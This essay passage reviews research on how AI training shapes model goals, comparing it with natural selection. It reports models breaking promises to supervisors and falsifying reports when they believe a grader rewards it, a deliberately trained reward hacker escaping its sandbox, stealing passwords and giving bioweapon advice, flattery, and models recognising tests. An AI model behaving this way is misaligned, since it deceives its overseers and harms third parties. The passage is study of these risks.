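Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with correct answers in Spanish, written entirely in capital letters. The model then answered in Spanish and in capitals on other subjects too. For another copy, they began every training example with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish, then removed the instruction for the test. This copy answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

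Tan and colleagues suggest that because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. They call the method inoculation prompting. Putting the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples of insecure code prevented nearly all of the broader misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A line that mentioned writing code but no flaws had no such effect.

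In another experiment, researchers first taught a small model to answer in Spanish when its instructions called it Bob. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish, though it had not worked before the model learned the association. The effect was weaker when they used the name Alice and capital letters instead. So what a model has already learned can change what it learns from the same examples, whereas natural selection had no comparable way to use what people knew.

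Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only with fine-tuning on written examples, and some later instructions could still bring out the unwanted trait. The method also depends on developers knowing which trait to name.

### Traits that training can and cannot select

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection closely enough for some of the same mathematics to apply. George Price's equation, which helped Hamilton revise his theory, says that a trait becomes more common to the extent that it goes along with success. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers have some trait, and that each round of training multiplies the weight of those answers by 1 + s relative to the others. The share then rises by

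p(1 − p)s / (1 + ps).

If s is 0.2, a trait found in half of all answers rises to 54.5% in one round. A trait found in 1% of answers rises to about 1.2% and takes around 25 rounds to reach half. A trait found in no answers stays at zero, however useful it would have been.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a very small artificial system. The reward depended on the quality of an action, and the researchers added a trait that tended to accompany quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common during training, and it became rarer when they made it accompany poor quality instead. The equation predicted the changes closely. Training could not increase the trait where no action showed it.

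The last result matches the poster's explanation that fitness-seeking never evolved because nobody ever planned for inclusive fitness. A pretrained model, by contrast, already gives some honest answers, which training can strengthen.

Similar reasoning seems to work for full-sized training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation that predicts how behaviours will change during reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand and how much the reward favours them. The researchers set its one adjustable number using a single run. Across 318 runs, the predicted improvement in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual improvement. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, which is a further reason to care about a model's character before reinforcement learning begins.

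The argument also applies to undesirable behaviour. Pretraining text contains plenty about tests, examiners and how to please them, so reinforcement learning may find and strengthen a habit of working out what the grader will reward.

### Do models come to pursue the reward?

A model that pursues high scores will behave like one that pursues its developers' aims as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told these motives apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

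Researchers had a language model write two sets of false documents, such as news articles and internal memos, numbering in the thousands. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. To the extent that each copy does what it believes the grader wants, rather than what it believes the leaders want, the model is seeking reward.

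The documents had to put the grader in conflict with someone else. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and the models tended to infer that other parties wanted the same thing. A model might then have followed the grader's wishes to please the user.

They applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it cannot finish the job without that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

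| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty would score well and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a similar pattern in a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

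The researchers also tested o3 on matters of taste, such as whether a program should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, the company's leaders and an invented European law. The model's preferences changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved, so reinforcement learning had made it more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

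To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version favoured. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests (reward hacking). The difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one.

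These results are evidence for R, the hypothesis that selection installs its own criterion as a goal when minds can represent that criterion during selection. Ancestral humans could not represent inclusive fitness, but o3 could represent a grader, and reinforcement learning moved its behaviour towards what it believed the grader would reward. So the objection seems right that having the concept matters. But the results give little reason for optimism, because the concept that gained influence was reward and not honesty.

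The evidence for R is limited, though. It comes mainly from coding tasks and one company's training run, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. Their measure also does not distinguish a model that pursues high scores for their own sake from one that pursues them as a means to something else.

### A model that cheats only when someone is keeping score

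In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic deliberately trained a model as large as the company's Opus models on 80 of its own training environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted system, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks.

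Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when there was no obvious grader and nothing to gain by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the task at hand. This differs greatly from emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault affected the model's whole character.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* suggests that Hacker-Opus may have treated cheating as part of passing its training, much as Betley's models could write insecure code for a class without becoming malicious. If so, pursuing reward in graded tasks might leave a model's ordinary character mostly unharmed. The post also describes a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who uses recent models in daily work. In that work, the models show the same irritating habits as elsewhere, such as an overexcited writing style, but none of the elaborate cheating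 that people report from tests. Nostalgebraist thinks quick habits carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while planned pursuit of a goal does not.

A barrier between graded and ordinary work would be reassuring if the model distinguished them as developers expect. Companies increasingly want AIs to run long projects with a measurable target, such as sales or the speed of a program. A model might treat every such project as a graded task.

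More varied training could also make reward-seeking more common. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which a habit that suits one kind of task competes with reasoning about how to get reward. A habit that helps with chess problems doesn't help with writing software, but working out what will score well can help with both. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. Nobody has shown that large systems follow the same pattern, though the trend in o3 is compatible with it.

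### Knowing a value and caring about it

Pessimists dispute the claim that early understanding helps. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and can likewise predict friendly people without being friendly. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box who has to predict conversations between two very alien creatures, and who becomes good at it after trillions of examples.

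This describes pretraining alone well, but it applies less well to the training that follows. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a concept the network had learned for predicting villains came to control its own answers after only a few thousand examples. Present models seem to need little further training to go from knowing how a character behaves to behaving that way, at least as far as anyone can tell from their answers.

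Pessimists can reply that training might strengthen the wrong concept. The commenter on the human feedback post who pointed out that many concepts are close to kindness called these imitations "pseudo-kindness". They earn high ratings now but would be worthless if a superintelligence pursued them. The commenter thought true kindness was so complex that training is much more likely to produce an imitation. The poster answered that a model needs a detailed idea of kindness to predict people as well as it does, but agreed that this idea would not match anyone's exactly.

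The poster therefore recommended training for corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or shut down the AI. Even an imperfectly corrigible AI might refuse to seize more computers, even if doing so would make it more helpful, because it would see that a corrigible AI does not do this. Small errors would then matter less than they would in an AI acting on its own idea of kindness. The commenter suspected that only a narrow range of near misses would be safe.

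Flattery is a real example of a close imitation of helpfulness. Human raters tend to reward answers they like, so training on their ratings can make a chatbot agree with people to the point of encouraging their delusions, as Booth notes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The models had already learned a great deal about real helpfulness from human writing, but the ratings still strengthened flattery along with it.

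The OpenAI experiment on good traits is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A model would do better on tests of truthfulness and fairness if it had become more truthful and fair, but also if it had become better at recognising what tests reward. Højmark and colleagues make this point about alignment tests in general. However, harmful instructions and later harmful training also had less effect on the OpenAI model, which is a little easier to explain if its character had changed.

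### Testing and correcting

William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the comparison with evolution is acceptable for showing that training doesn't automatically produce the intended goals, but is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. Developers are trying to make AIs that behave well in new surroundings, whereas evolution did not select creatures for pursuing inclusive fitness in new surroundings. Developers can shape a model's mind throughout training, partly see inside it, and observe it in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also train against a general desire for power or reproduction, which evolution strongly rewarded.

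Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the argument. On his reading, evolution and various AI examples support only the book's starting point, that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood even within a single training run. The book then adds that some of these complications are hard to notice and hard to fix, and that some would appear only after an AI had reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Gillen thinks MacAskill's list concerns the whole process of developing an AI, including people's responses to what they find, and so does not weaken the starting point. If the list is meant to show that developers can find and fix the complications, Gillen thinks the strange behaviour of existing models is evidence that they can't.

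A commenter objected that the book does not carefully distinguish a single run from the whole process, and that few readers would read it as Gillen does. If the argument applies only to training without human checks, the book needs to explain what follows for actual companies, which do check.

Gillen is right that the human example can neither support nor refute a prediction of doom unless we also ask how well developers can find and fix mistakes. The experimental evidence on that question is mixed, but it includes a way to detect misalignment and a way to correct it, and natural selection had nothing like either. In Wang and colleagues' study, the feature linked to dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while ordinary tests still found no misalignment. They also reversed a severe case with 120 examples.

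However, Wang and colleagues were looking for a known fault soon after brief training. Hacker-Opus is closer to what a developer might face in practice. One of the researchers remarked that it was very hard to tell from ordinary tests of its behaviour that it was misaligned. Fixing such a model may be harder still. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers punish a reward-seeking model for misbehaving, it may learn only that the behaviour scores badly in that setting.

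Rewarding a model for how it reaches an answer might help. Booth describes a method from the company Goodfire that does this using small detectors inside the network. Models solving maths puzzles were told not to open an answer file, but normal training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces cheating, but has so far tried it only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones.

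### Extending the results to more capable systems

A test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which models recognised a choice between user and grader as a test, and sided with the user because they thought the real graders would reward this. That is partly why the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating them in the instructions. A more capable model might also see through these false beliefs, although the researchers found no clear sign of this in their experiments.

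Some situations may be impossible to stage. In the discussion of Gillen's reply, one commenter compared the problem to finding out how a man would behave as emperor of the galaxy. Testers could give him power gradually, but he might behave well until he had enough. They could try to convince him that he was already emperor, but he would probably not believe them. The commenter concluded that both methods would fail. That is too strong as a general claim, because a man who abuses a little power has revealed something important, though good behaviour with a little power is much weaker evidence of what he would do with a great deal.

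An AI's concepts can also change, and the experiments cannot show how it would respond to ideas it formed through years of its own research, after its motives had settled. The experiments concern ideas such as honesty and villainy, which models learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins.
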